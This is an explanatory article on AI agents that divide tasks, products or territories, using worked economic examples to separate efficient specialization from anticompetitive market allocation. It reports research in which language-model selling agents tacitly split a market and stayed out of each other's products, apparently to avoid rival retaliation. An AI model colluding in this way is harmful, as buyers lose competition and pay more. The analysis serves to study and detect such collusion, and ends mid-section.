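# When AI agents divide up tasks, products or territories: telling efficient specialization from harmful market allocation

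## What does it mean for AI agents to divide up work or markets?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on behalf of a person or firm, without instructions for every step. Firms use them to run warehouses and set prices, among other things. Agents that interact repeatedly often settle into a pattern where each keeps to certain tasks, products, customers or places. Economists know this pattern well from people and companies, and explain it in two ways. The division can lower costs, because each party does the work that suits it. It can also end competition between rivals, who then charge more.

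Efficient specialization and harmful market allocation can look alike, as two invented cases show. In the first, a firm runs two agents that steer robots through its warehouse. After some weeks, one agent fetches everything from the first aisle and the other everything from the second. The robots stop blocking each other, and orders leave sooner. In the second case, two rival firms each have an agent that decides how much to sell of two products. Both agents start by selling both products, but after some weeks one sells only the first and the other only the second. A log of who did what would look the same in both cases, but in the second, buyers of each product now have only one seller.

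*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a simulated market, where agents built on language models divided two products between them. In some runs, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Those costs alone would give each firm a legitimate reason to favour one product, so the split by itself does little to show whether the agents were specializing efficiently or allocating the market harmfully.

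### Why dividing work can make everyone better off

Agents specialize when each one mainly does some of the tasks or makes some of the products, whatever the cause. The classic argument for specialization uses Adam Smith's 1776 example of a pin factory, in *Of the Division of Labor* (Econlib edition). Ten men who divided the steps of pin-making could make 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, while none of them could have made twenty a day working alone and untrained. Smith gave three reasons: workers get faster at a task with practice, they lose no time switching between tasks, and people who do one task all day invent machines that make it easier.

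It is unclear how far these reasons apply to software. A program does not dawdle between jobs as Smith's country weaver did, and a copy of a trained agent is as practised as the original. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) doubt for similar reasons that specialization is always best for artificial agents. They compare a specialist team, whose members handle different steps of a job, with a generalist team, whose members each do all the steps, working in parallel.

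Agents can also gain from dividing work because their abilities differ, even if practice doesn't make them faster. Suppose agent A takes 2 minutes to pick an order and 3 minutes to pack it, while agent B takes 6 minutes to pick and 4 to pack. A is faster at both tasks. If each agent handles its own orders from start to finish, A completes 12 an hour and B completes 6, for a total of 18.

They can ship more orders by dividing the work according to how much picking each gives up to pack an order. A could pick one and a half orders in the 3 minutes it needs to pack one, while B could pick only two-thirds of an order in the 4 minutes it needs. Less picking is therefore lost when B does the packing, even though B is the slower packer. Economists say that B has a comparative advantage in packing and A in picking. If B packs for the whole hour, it can pack 15 orders, and A has time to pick 21 and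 pack the other 6. Together they ship 21 orders instead of 18.

With the same figures, a division of work can be inefficient. If B only picks, it manages 10 an hour, and the pair can ship at most 16 orders, fewer than with no division. If B packs but a rule bars A from packing, the pair can ship at most the 15 orders B packs. So a neat separation of roles is weak evidence of efficiency, even between agents that have no reason to work against each other.

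David Ricardo's 1817 example of comparative advantage, in Econlib's edition of *On Foreign Trade*, uses countries instead of agents. England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs 90 and 80 for the same amounts. If each country makes both goods, they use the labour of 390 men in total, but they can produce the same output with 360 if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine. The countries then trade, and the saving reaches consumers. That last step depends on the terms of sale, which comparative advantage alone does not determine.

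Adam Smith wrote that when a division of labour benefits the public, it does so more "the freer and more general the competition". But he also thought that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public". The Adam Smith Institute's *On the Division of Labour* reprints both remarks.

### When rivals divide a market

Market allocation is a split of products, customers or territories among rivals that keeps them from competing with each other. The U.S. Department of Justice's public primer, *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, describes all three forms. Under a split by customer, each firm sells only to its own list of buyers and refuses the others, or quotes them a price so high that they will decline. Under a split by territory, each firm sells only in its own area. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces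 American competition law alongside the Department, gives the example of a chemical company that agreed not to sell in North America if another would not sell in Japan. Under a split by product, each firm drops a product line that the other keeps, as the two selling agents did.

Price fixing differs from market allocation. Firms that fix prices agree on what to charge, or on part of it such as a discount or surcharge, and may still sell to the same buyers. Firms that allocate a market don't need to discuss prices. Each sets its own, but its buyers have no other seller to turn to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023) describes a case from the highway crack-sealing business. The president of a paving company offered to stop competing for projects in Nebraska and South Dakota if his largest competitor would stop bidding in Montana and Wyoming. The offer included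 no prices, but in phone calls that investigators recorded, he explained that the lack of competition would mean higher margins for both.

Price fixing may show up as identical prices over a long period, whereas market allocation shows up when a firm suddenly stops selling in a territory or to a customer. The firm may have an innocent reason for stopping, such as losing money on deliveries there. The Department cautions that suspicious patterns are reasons to investigate but are not proof.

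American prosecutors use "market allocation" to refer to agreements. Researchers who study software agents apply the idea more widely. Lin and colleagues, for example, use "market division" even though their agents had no channel for reaching an agreement. The wider sense is more useful for describing what agents do, but whether the law covers a split without an agreement is a separate question.

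### Whom the agents serve

The warehouse agents differ from the two sellers mainly in that they share a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. Orders shipped by either agent count equally for the firm, and if the agents settle on a bad division, the firm bears the loss and has good reason to change it. The division also takes no choice away from customers, because the two aisles never competed for their business. The firm may overcharge its customers, but it could do that however it assigned its aisles. Similarly, American prosecutors who charge an illegal agreement must show an understanding between independent businesses or individuals.

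When agents act for rival principals, each succeeds partly at the other's expense, and this rivalry protects buyers. A split that raises both firms' profits may do so by lowering their costs, by making buyers pay more, or both. We can't tell which from the profit figures alone. Agents can be rivals even when they run on the same software. Lin and colleagues always paired two copies of one language model, and the copies were still rivals because each was tasked with maximizing its own firm's profit.

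Having agents work for separate principals can change results even when nobody is selling anything. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes scenarios in which four to sixteen researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The experiments compared a single agent serving everybody with an arrangement in which each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value of completed work, and the separate agents achieved 30%. Larger teams did worse partly because many of their agents never acted and others spent the budget on work they did not finish. These are coordination failures, and they provide little evidence about competition. Divided loyalty cannot be the whole cause, because teams of four and eight outdid the single agent once they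 had a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value, even though every researcher still had a separate agent.

### Measuring who gains and who loses

Judging whether a split harms buyers requires a measure of harm and a baseline for comparison. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, summed over all purchases. Total surplus adds the sellers' profits. A change can raise total surplus and still leave buyers worse off, so whether a split counts as harmful sometimes depends on which measure is used.

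The usual point of comparison is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The competitive benchmark is the equilibrium of a single period, when sellers have no later periods to consider.

What that benchmark looks like depends on how firms compete. In Cournot competition, named after the economist who first analysed it, firms choose quantities and the total on sale determines the price. Suppose that two firms can each make a product for 40 a unit, and that buyers will take a total of Q units at a price of 100 − Q. If one firm makes 20 units, the other earns q × (100 − 20 − q − 40), or q × (40 − q), from making q units. That is largest when q is 20. Twenty units each is therefore an equilibrium, with a price of 60. In Bertrand competition firms name prices instead. With identical products, buyers go to the cheaper firm, and the two undercut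 each other until the price reaches cost, here 40. (If the products differ somewhat, prices settle above cost.)

| Who sells | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Sellers' profits | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms competing in prices | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Two firms competing in quantities | 60 | 40 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| One firm, while the other stays out | 70 | 30 | 450 | 900 | 1,350 |

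Now suppose there are two such products. If the firms compete in quantities for both, they earn 800 apiece. If they split the products, each selling only one, they earn 900 apiece. Buyers lose 700, while the firms together gain 200. The other 500 is lost because the firms no longer make some units that buyers value at more than they cost to produce. The firms have equal costs in this example, so the split brings no savings to offset the loss.

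The concentration index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares, so two equal sellers give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and a single seller gives 1. After the split, the index is 1 for each product but still 0.5 for the two products combined, so the result depends on how the market is defined. The index also doesn't show why a market is concentrated, and each of the two warehouse aisles would score 1 as well. Lin and colleagues therefore use it only to detect a division, and judge harm separately by comparing consumer surplus with its level in the one-period equilibrium.

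In the example, while one firm sells its 30 units, the other could enter with 15 and earn 225 in that period. If it stays out, something other than that period's profit must be holding it back. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) distinguishes two possibilities: explicit collusion, which firms maintain through an agreement, and tacit collusion, in which they coordinate without communicating because each recognises that its own results depend on how the others react. The OECD is concerned that algorithms, which can detect and answer a price cut very quickly, may spread tacit collusion beyond the markets with very few sellers where observers used to find it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) measures such responses by testing whether a rival answers a price cut more aggressively than it would if it cared only about current profit.

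### How the agents decide

Most experiments on these questions use one of two types of agent. The older type learns by reinforcement: the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward such as profit, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward over the long run. In a common form called Q-learning, the program keeps a table with one number, Q, for every combination of a situation and an action. A situation might be the prices that both firms charged last time, and an action the price to charge next. The number is an estimate of all future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the program updates the entry it has just used:

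new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and γ sets how much weight it gives the future, both between 0 and 1. The program usually picks the action with the highest number, but occasionally tries another at random. It has no built-in concept of a market or a competitor. If two such programs divide a market, they learned to do so by trial and error.

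A language-model agent, by contrast, is built on a model trained on huge amounts of text. The model receives written instructions and recent data and replies in writing, and ordinary software turns the reply into an action. In Lin and colleagues' market, each agent saw results from up to fifteen past rounds. Every round it also rewrote two files, one for its plans and one for its insights, which it could read in the next round. Such an agent can draw on a good deal of information about business from its training before it makes its first sale. It also leaves written reasons that an investigator can read, though these may not be the true cause of its behaviour.

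With either type, an outsider first sees that each agent does nearly all of one task, or makes nearly all the sales of one product, to one group of customers or in one territory. What further facts show whether the split helps or harms the buyers, the principals, or those it shuts out?

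## When does a division of products leave buyers and society better off?

The two firms in the earlier example had equal costs, so splitting the products saved them nothing. Firms with different costs can save money by splitting products if each keeps the one it makes more cheaply. Whether the saving outweighs the harm from lost competition depends on how much their costs differ and how the firms would otherwise have competed.

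### Two firms and two products

Suppose that two firms can each make products A and B. One firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while the other makes B for 40 and A for 50. The price of each product is 100 minus half the quantity sold. Lin and colleagues used the same costs and demand. Because the two products are symmetric, the surplus figures below are for one product.

The first case is competition in quantities, where the low-cost maker produces x units and the high-cost maker produces y. The low-cost maker earns x × (100 − (x + y)/2 − 40), which is largest when x = 60 − y/2. The high-cost maker earns y × (100 − (x + y)/2 − 50), which is largest when y = 50 − x/2. Both conditions hold only when x is 46.7 and y is 26.7. The firms then sell 73.3 units at a price of 63.3. Consumer surplus is half the quantity times the difference between 100 and the price, or 1,344. The firms earn 1,089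 and 356, so total surplus is 2,789.

Now suppose the firms divide the products and each keeps the one it makes for 40. The low-cost maker, alone in the market, earns x × (60 − x/2) from selling x units. It maximizes profit by selling 60 units at a price of 70, even though the other firm could still make some profit by entering. Consumer surplus falls by 444 to 900, the firms' profit rises by 356 to 1,800, and total surplus falls by 89 to 2,700.

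That loss of 89 is the net result of a saving and a larger loss. The high-cost maker used to produce 26.7 units. The low-cost maker now makes half of them, 13.3 units, for 10 less each, which saves 133. Nobody makes the other 13.3. Buyers valued those at about 66.7 each on average, and they cost 50 each to make, so society loses 222.

If the makers compete on price instead, the low-cost maker can undercut its rival by charging just under 50, and it then serves everyone. It sells about 100 units, consumer surplus is about 2,500, and total surplus is about 3,500.

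| Who sells the product | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profits | Total surplus | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms, competing in quantities | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1,344 | 1,444 | 2,789 | 0.54 |
| Low-cost maker, after a division | 70 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1 |
| Low-cost maker, under price competition | just under 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1 |
| High-cost maker, after a division the wrong way round | 75 | 50 | 625 | 1,250 | 1,875 | 1 |

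The concentration index is 1 for both the best and the worst outcomes in the table. Sales figures alone don't show that the high-cost maker holds the price down under price competition. It does so without selling anything, because it would win the buyers if the price rose above 50.

Total surplus can rise even when the index rises. If both firms' costs were 45, quantity competition would give the same price of 63.3, an index of 0.5 and a total surplus of 2,689. With costs of 40 and 50, the index is higher, at 0.54, and total surplus is higher by 100 because the lower-cost firm makes more of the units. Cowan (2024) shows in *Welfare-Increasing Monopolization* that, for a family of demand curves that includes this one, the industry's profit rises in proportion to the index if total output stays the same.

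### How large must the cost difference be?

The lower cost stays at 40 while the higher one varies. The gap between the two costs is d. The gap between the lower cost and 100, the price at which buyers stop buying, is a, which is 60 here. Under quantity competition, the low-cost maker sells 2(a + d)/3 units and the high-cost maker sells 2(a − 2d)/3. Adding consumer surplus to both profits gives a total surplus of (8a² − 8ad + 11d²)/9.

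After a division the high-cost maker produces nothing, so d no longer matters and total surplus is twice 3a²/8. (The doubling comes from the slope of demand and makes no difference to the comparison.) The two totals are equal when d is 5a/22, which is about 13.6, and again when d is a/2, which is 30. These values mark off three ranges:

- **Gap below about 13.6:** division lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus. The high-cost maker's units cost only a little more than its rival's, and its presence keeps the price down.
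- **Gap from about 13.6 to 30:** division raises total surplus but still hurts buyers. Many of the high-cost maker's sales replace units that its rival would have made for much less.
- **Gap of 30 or more:** the high-cost maker's unit cost is at least 70, which is what its rival charges when alone. It cannot sell at a profit, so it stays out unprompted.

| Cost gap | Change for buyers if the firms divide | Change in profits | Change in total surplus |
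|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −700 | +200 | −500 |
| 10 | −444 | +356 | −89 |
| 20 | −211 | +289 | +78 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Society can lose much more from a division than it can gain. Total surplus rises by at most 82, at a gap of about 22, but falls by 500 when costs are equal. The firms gain from dividing at every gap below 30. They gain most at a gap of 12, where total surplus falls, so their willingness to divide is not evidence that dividing is efficient.

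If both firms make both products at a unit cost of 50, quantity competition gives a price of 66.7 and a total surplus of 2,222. If the firms divide the products between them, the price rises to 75 and total surplus falls to 1,875. Consumer surplus drops from 1,111 to 625, while profits rise only from 1,111 to 1,250.

The middle range exists only if the firms would otherwise have competed in quantities. Under price competition the low-cost maker already serves everyone, so a division does not change costs and only lets that maker raise its price. Total surplus under price competition is 3,600 − d², which is above 2,700 whenever the gap d is below 30. Anyone who defends a division on grounds of total surplus therefore has to show how the firms would have competed without it.

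Lahiri and Ono derived the result behind the middle range in 1988. They showed that total surplus in a single market can rise when a high-cost firm leaves, if that firm's market share is small enough. With two firms and straight-line demand, the share must be below 0.308, as Cowan confirms. The high-cost maker's share is 0.308 when the cost gap is 13.6. With costs of 40 and 50, its share is 0.364, so removing it lowers total surplus.

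Lahiri and Ono concluded from the same reasoning that helping a small firm cut its costs can lower total surplus. Suppose the high-cost maker cuts its unit cost from 70 to 62. It starts to sell, and consumer surplus rises from 900 to 1,067. But it takes some of those sales from a rival that makes each unit for 40, so total surplus falls from 2,700 to 2,618.

The cut-off also depends on the shape of demand. The share of 0.308 applies when demand is a straight line. If demand curves so that buyers give up few units as the price rises towards their limit, Cowan finds that removing a firm with as much as 46% of the market can raise total surplus. If it curves the other way, the cut-off falls towards zero. Removing one of two firms always lowers total surplus when demand has a constant elasticity above 1, meaning that every 1% rise in price cuts sales by the same percentage, which is more than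 1%. Lahiri and Ono had not allowed for such cases. With three or more firms, removing a very inefficient one can raise total surplus even with this kind of demand.

An analyst would therefore need fairly precise knowledge of both firms' costs, how they compete and the curvature of demand to tell whether a real division falls in the middle range. Cowan is cautious about using the result in policy. Consumer surplus falls in all of these models when a firm leaves, and companies could misuse the argument to protect market power they should not have.

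### Should buyers' welfare or total welfare count?

In the middle range, whether a division does harm depends on whose gains count. Competition authorities have faced this question mainly in mergers, which can also lower costs while reducing competition. Under a consumer welfare standard, an authority blocks a merger that would leave buyers worse off. Under a total welfare standard, it gives the firms' gains the same weight as the buyers' losses. The two terms are easily confused because the American legal scholar Robert Bork called his total welfare standard "consumer welfare", as Farrell and Katz (2006) point out in *The Economics of Welfare Standards in Antitrust*.

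Heyer (2006) argues for a total welfare standard in *Welfare Standards and Merger Analysis*. The people who own and run firms are consumers too, so ignoring their gains needs a justification. Concern for the poor doesn't provide one, because the buyers may be richer than the sellers. Heyer imagines all the Mercedes repair shops in an area merging and raising prices by 25%, which moves money from owners of expensive cars to owners of garages. Taxes and benefits can redistribute income far more accurately than competition law, and a larger total leaves more to redistribute.

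The consumer standard also excludes many real savings. A firm bases its price on the cost of making one more unit, so a saving in fixed costs, which do not vary with output, normally leaves the price unchanged. Heyer describes a firm whose factory has enough idle space to make everything its competitor produces. If the two merged and moved all production there, the competitor's plant would be free for some other use. Society would gain, but an authority using the consumer standard would block the merger if it raised prices even slightly. Glick et al. object that a reduction in costs is not always a saving, because part of it may be income that suppliers have lost.

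Farrell and Katz agree that total surplus is a sensible final goal, but they doubt that authorities should decide each case by estimating it, since firms choose which deals to propose. They take this argument from the economist Bruce Lyons, and the two-product market can illustrate it. Suppose the cost gap is 20 and the firms can either divide the products or share their cheaper methods free of charge. If they share, each firm makes both products for 40 and they keep competing in quantities.

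| What the firms do (cost gap of 20) | Each firm's profit from both products | Consumer surplus per product | Total surplus per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,511 | 1,111 | 2,622 |
| Share their methods | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Divide the products | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |

Both plans raise total surplus, so an authority using the total standard would allow either. The firms would choose to divide because they earn more that way. Under the consumer standard they may not divide, so they share their methods, and total surplus ends up 500 higher. But if the firms had no means of sharing their methods, the consumer standard would block the division and society would forgo a gain of 78. Farrell and Katz find that existing work doesn't establish which situation is more common.

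Lobbying gives another reason to favour buyers. Firms with a lot at stake lobby the authorities, but each buyer has too little at stake to bother. An authority told to look after buyers may therefore strike a fairer balance than one told to weigh everybody equally. Farrell and Katz note, however, that weighing everybody equally gives the better result if firms have no influence over the authority.

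Authorities also know less about a firm's costs than the firm does, and under a total standard firms gain by exaggerating their savings. Farrell and Katz discuss addressing this by requiring a commitment that protects buyers, for example on price. If the firms still want to go ahead, they must expect a gain that does not come from buyers.

With costs of 40 and 50, each firm could promise to keep charging 63.3 after the division. It would then earn 1,711, up from 1,444. The extra 267 is exactly what the firms save by moving 26.7 units to the cheaper maker. If both firms' costs were 40, they would gain nothing from a division with the same kind of promise. The promise is difficult to enforce because somebody has to work out what the competitive price would have been, revise it as conditions change, and make sure the firms don't cut quality instead.

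Estimates of total surplus can be badly wrong if they start from the wrong baseline. The legal scholar Hovenkamp (2013) criticises the usual models for assuming that a market was competitive before the firms gained power over it. In most real cases it was not, which makes buyers' losses relatively larger. In the two-product market, someone who assumed that the price of 63.3 equalled cost would put the loss on the 13.3 missing units at 44 instead of 222. Given the saving of 133, they would conclude that the division adds 89 to total surplus, when it actually removes 89.

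A Canadian court may have made this mistake in the Superior Propane merger case. According to Farrell and Katz, it apparently believed the merger should pass a total welfare standard but fail a consumer welfare standard. The economists Thomas Ross and Ralph Winter argued that the court drastically underestimated the loss from the merger by treating the pre-merger price as equal to cost.

Until December 2023, Canadian law protected a harmful merger if its efficiency gains outweighed the harm to competition. Parliament repealed that defence because it had let harmful mergers proceed, as Canada's Competition Bureau (2023) explains. According to the Bureau's *Important amendments to modernize the Competition Act receive Royal Assent* (2023), the repeal also covers collaborations between firms that remain separate, which matters here because rivals who divide their products do not merge.

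The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026, which apply to mergers notified from January 2027. They give more detail on how the Commission will assess claimed efficiencies, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). But firms may grow only if their customers also gain, according to Paperjam's *Fusions* (2026). A division in the middle range would fail that condition because the firms keep all of the gain.

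American courts don't fully follow either standard. If a high-cost firm in the middle range enters its rival's market, total surplus falls, yet Farrell and Katz would be surprised if any court condemned it for entering. A monopolist that charges a high price hurts buyers, but that alone is not illegal. In their account, conduct breaks the law only if it both restricts competition in the ordinary sense and harms buyers or efficiency. Some scholars would stop measuring welfare altogether. *The New Merger Guidelines*, published by the economics institute INET, explains their argument that Congress chose to protect competition itself because it serves several social goals.

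### What a single period leaves out

The example treats unit costs as fixed and every unit as identical. Real divisions can change both, and the changes may take years to appear.

Economies of scale can make a division more attractive. Suppose each firm pays a fixed cost F per period to keep a product line open, regardless of output. When two firms compete in a product, both pay F, and a division saves one of those payments. With unit costs of 40 and 50, a division raises total surplus if F is above 89. The high-cost firm earns 356 from the product before paying F, so if F is above 356, it closes the line even without a division. Between those values, society gains from the division, but buyers still lose 444 because fixed costs don't affect the price. Buyers can benefit only if larger volumes also make each additional unit cheaper to produce.

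Even then, a firm without competitors keeps part of the saving. With straight-line demand, it lowers its price by only half of any fall in unit cost. Its unit cost would have to fall by a third, from 40 to 26.7, to bring the price back from 70 to 63.3.

Specialization may also improve a product enough that buyers will pay more for every unit. They would have to value each unit 13.3 higher for consumer surplus to return to 1,344, and the price would then be 76.7. A price increase therefore doesn't prove harm when the product has changed. But the seller also risks less by letting quality slip, and buyers who preferred the other firm's version can no longer buy it. Heyer similarly argues that even a merger that lowers prices can harm buyers whose favourite version disappears.

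The effect on innovation is harder to predict. Heyer notes that firms that merge can stop duplicating each other's research and put the money into different projects. Firms that divide products might do the same, and higher profits can also pay for research. But a firm gains less from improving a product when no rival can take its customers.

Barbini and Renié (2026) argue in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the margins of price over cost. They write for BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigns for stricter merger control. Evidence about mergers also applies only partly to divisions of products. A merger puts both research teams under one owner, whereas firms that divide products remain separate, and either could later enter the other's market with a new product.

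Learning by doing makes it harder to tell whether costs caused a division. After the split, the low-cost maker produces 60 units per period instead of 46.7, so it gains experience faster, while the other firm gains none. If practice lowers the low-cost maker's unit cost from 40 to 35 and the other firm's cost stays at 50, the gap grows from 10 to 15. That is just wide enough for the division to raise total surplus compared with quantity competition at the new costs. If the firms had kept competing, both might have learned, and the gap might never have widened. An analyst who measured costs only after the split could mistake the wider gap for the reason the firms divided the market.

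## Why would an agent stay out of a market it could profitably enter?

Once the two firms have divided the products, each could earn more in the next round by also selling the other's product. In the example with costs of 40 and 50, the rival sells 60 units of its product at 70. If the other firm adds 20 units at a cost of 50 each, the price falls to 60, and that firm earns 200 on top of the 1,800 from its own product. Yet the agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment never returned to a product once they had given it up.

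Sometimes entering the market would not actually be profitable, or the agent does not know that it would be. If the agent does know, it may be staying out because it expects the rival to retaliate.

### Innocent reasons to stay out

The simplest reason is a cost gap of 30 or more, which leaves no profit in the rival's product. If this is why a firm stays out, its higher costs should appear in its purchase and wage records, and it should start selling if those costs fall or the rival's price rises. A small gap can leave entry profitable. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, the costs were 49 and 50, and the agents still divided the products, although entering against a rival selling its most profitable quantity would have added about 300 to profit in that round.

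Entry may also cost money up front, for a licence or a warehouse. Suppose the newcomer and the rival then both sell the rival's product, each choosing its quantity, while the rival leaves the newcomer's own product alone. The newcomer earns 356 a round. If it values each round's profit at 90% of the round before, those profits are worth about 3,560 in total, so only an entry cost above that would keep it out. What the firm paid to enter similar markets would show whether a cost that high is realistic.

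Limited capacity explains why a firm stays out of a profitable market only when the limit is tight. Suppose the firm can make only 60 units and uses them all for its own product. The last few units add almost nothing to its profit, because selling them lowers the price of all the others. If it made 10 units of the rival's product instead, its profit would rise from 1,800 to 1,900. Capacity keeps this firm out only if it can make 40 units or fewer. A firm with so little capacity would always run at its limit, and would start making the second product soon after expanding.

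Economies of scale can make small-scale entry unprofitable. If the firm can make the rival's product only in batches of 40 or more, selling one batch lowers the price to 50, which is the firm's unit cost, so it earns no profit. Production records would show the minimum batch size. If this is why the firm stays out, we would expect it to avoid small batches in markets where it does not meet this rival, too.

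An agent may also not know that it could profit by entering. Lin and colleagues' agents did not know their rival's payoffs, and a learning program can stop trying a market after a few bad results, even if it doesn't expect a rival to retaliate. The absence of the option from the agent's working notes would support this explanation, especially if the agent entered soon after someone pointed it out.

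### How a threat can keep an agent out

If none of these reasons applies, the firm may still stay out because its rival would respond by selling the firm's own product. Both firms would then return to ordinary quantity competition, and each would earn 1,444 a round from the two products together.

Let w be the weight the firm gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now, like γ in Q-learning. Staying out earns 1,800 every round. Entering earns 2,000 once and 1,444 in every later round, so the firm gains 200 now and loses 356 a round from then on. A loss one round ahead counts w times as much as a loss today, a loss two rounds ahead w² times, and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − w). The firm therefore stays out if

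200 ≤ 356 × w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 200/556 = 0.36.

Most firms would meet this condition easily. A firm that decides every day and discounts the future at 5% a year has a w above 0.999. The rival also doesn't have to retaliate forever. If both firms compete for a single round and then return to dividing the market, a w of 0.56 is enough.

The weight needed depends on the cost gap between the two makers of each product:

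| Cost gap | One-time gain from entering | Loss in each later round | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 200 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 200 | 356 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 50 | 289 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | no threat needed |

A cost gap makes entry less attractive, so a weaker threat is enough to prevent it. At a gap of 20, a firm can truthfully cite its higher costs as an innocent explanation for staying out, but it would still enter without the threat.

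The calculation shows only that a threat could sustain the division. Equally patient firms could also keep competing in both products forever, since neither gains by withdrawing while the other competes. Lin and colleagues take the lack of re-entry as a sign that their agents understood it would bring retaliation, but the sales record would be the same if the agents had simply stopped considering the other product.

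Firms rarely put in writing a threat to enter a rival's market in retaliation, but Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, describe an Australian case where one did. Rural Press and Waikerie published newspapers in different towns along the Murray River. When Waikerie began selling its paper and advertising in Mannum, Rural Press drafted a letter warning that it might have to expand into areas it had not traditionally served. Waikerie promptly left Mannum. Australian courts found that the two companies had made an anti-competitive agreement and fined both.

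### Rivals that meet in several markets

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) sets out the standard theory of multimarket contact, where the same rivals meet in several markets. In its model, firms compete repeatedly in every market and collude by restraining their prices or quantities. A firm that cheats in one market can be punished in all of them, so a cheating firm may as well cheat everywhere at once. Collusion holds if the total gain from cheating everywhere is smaller than the total later loss from punishment.

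Contact makes no difference in this model if the markets, firms and technology are identical. Suppose both firms have unit costs of 40 and each restricts itself to 30 units of a product, which earns it 900 a round. By secretly making 45 units, a firm would gain 113 once and then lose 100 a round after competition resumed. Collusion therefore requires a w of at least 0.53. A second identical product doubles both the gain and the loss, so the minimum w is still 0.53.

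Contact across markets can help firms collude when the markets differ. Suppose cheating gains a firm 100 in one market and costs it 150 a round afterwards, while in another market it gains 150 and costs 100 a round. Considered separately, collusion requires the firm to place a weight of at least 0.4 on the next round's profit in the first market and 0.6 in the second. If cheating in either market ends collusion in both, a firm that cheats would do so in both at once, gaining 250 and then losing 250 a round. A weight of 0.5 is then enough to sustain collusion in both markets, because the extra deterrence in the first makes up for the shortfall in the second.

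When production costs differ between firms or there are scale economies, multimarket contact lets firms develop "spheres of influence" and sustain higher prices and profits, according to Neubauer's (1999) summary of the theory. The firms with costs of 40 and 50 fit that description. We would expect each to concentrate on the product it makes at lower cost whether it was saving costs or colluding, so this pattern alone does not show which is happening.

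*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* concludes that meeting in several markets, even identical ones, always makes collusion easier for firms that value each extra unit of profit less as they earn more. It attributes this diminishing value to taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets. For such a firm, cheating in every market at once is worth less than the total extra profit suggests. An agent rewarded in strict proportion to profit would not have this reason to collude.

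*Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* supports the general idea with evidence from airlines. Carriers that meet in few markets do not cooperate on fares, while those that meet in many coordinate almost perfectly. Learning agents may behave differently. Dividing customers into more segments reduced collusion between Q-learning programs in simulations by Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*).

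### Agreements to stay at home

Belleflamme and Bloch (2004), in *Market sharing agreements and collusive networks*, study firms that promise not to enter each other's territory, whereas Bernheim and Whinston's firms are already in every market. In the basic version, firms and markets are symmetric, and each firm has a home market but would like to sell in all the others. Any two firms can agree to stay out of each other's home market. A firm's profit in a market falls as more firms sell there, and the proportional fall is largest when there are few sellers.

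Suppose there are three firms with unit costs of 40 and demand is the same as before. A firm earns 1,800 in a market it has to itself, 800 if it shares the market with one other firm, and 450 if it shares with two. If all three sell everywhere, two of them won't sign an agreement to stay out of each other's home markets, because each would gain 350 at home and lose 450 abroad. But if all three already have agreements with one another, each earns 1,800, and a firm that cancelled one agreement would earn only 1,600. This example illustrates Belleflamme and Bloch's main result, that stable networks consist of groups in which every firm has an agreement with every other, and that these groups must exceed a minimum size.

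These networks typically contain fewer agreements than would be best for the industry but more than would be best for society. However, Belleflamme and Bloch (2001), in the working-paper version, found that when firms or markets differ, there may be too few agreements from society's point of view.

The model assumes that agreements are enforceable, an assumption that *Collusive networks in market-sharing agreements under the presence of an antitrust authority* (Roldán, 2012) makes explicit. Without enforcement, the group of three is fragile, because a firm that cancelled both its agreements at once would earn 450 at home and 800 in each of the other markets, or 2,050 in total. Roldán adds an antitrust authority that inspects firms at random and discovers all the agreements of any firm it inspects. More frequent inspections break up small groups first and make firms in large groups more inclined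 to cancel all their agreements at once. The model can show which agreements firms would want, but it can't explain why agents without a contract would stay out.

### When rivals can see entry coming

Byford and Gans explain how firms can stay out of each other's markets without a contract. Their firms are identical, and there are at least as many markets as firms. At the start of each round, every firm chooses which markets to be in. The firms then see who is in each market before setting prices or quantities. Each extra seller lowers a market's total profit, but a firm that enters eventually recovers the cost of entry, even with every other firm present. Firms stay out of markets assigned to others because, if any firm enters one, all of them enter every market from the next round on.

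With two firms, one market each and no entry cost, the condition is simple. Let M be the profit of a firm alone in a market and D the profit of each firm when two compete there. Entering gains D once and then loses M − 2D a round, so the division holds if w is at least D/(M − D). The lower the profit from competing, the easier it is to keep firms apart. This table compares a division with an arrangement where two equal firms sell in both markets and share the monopoly profit:

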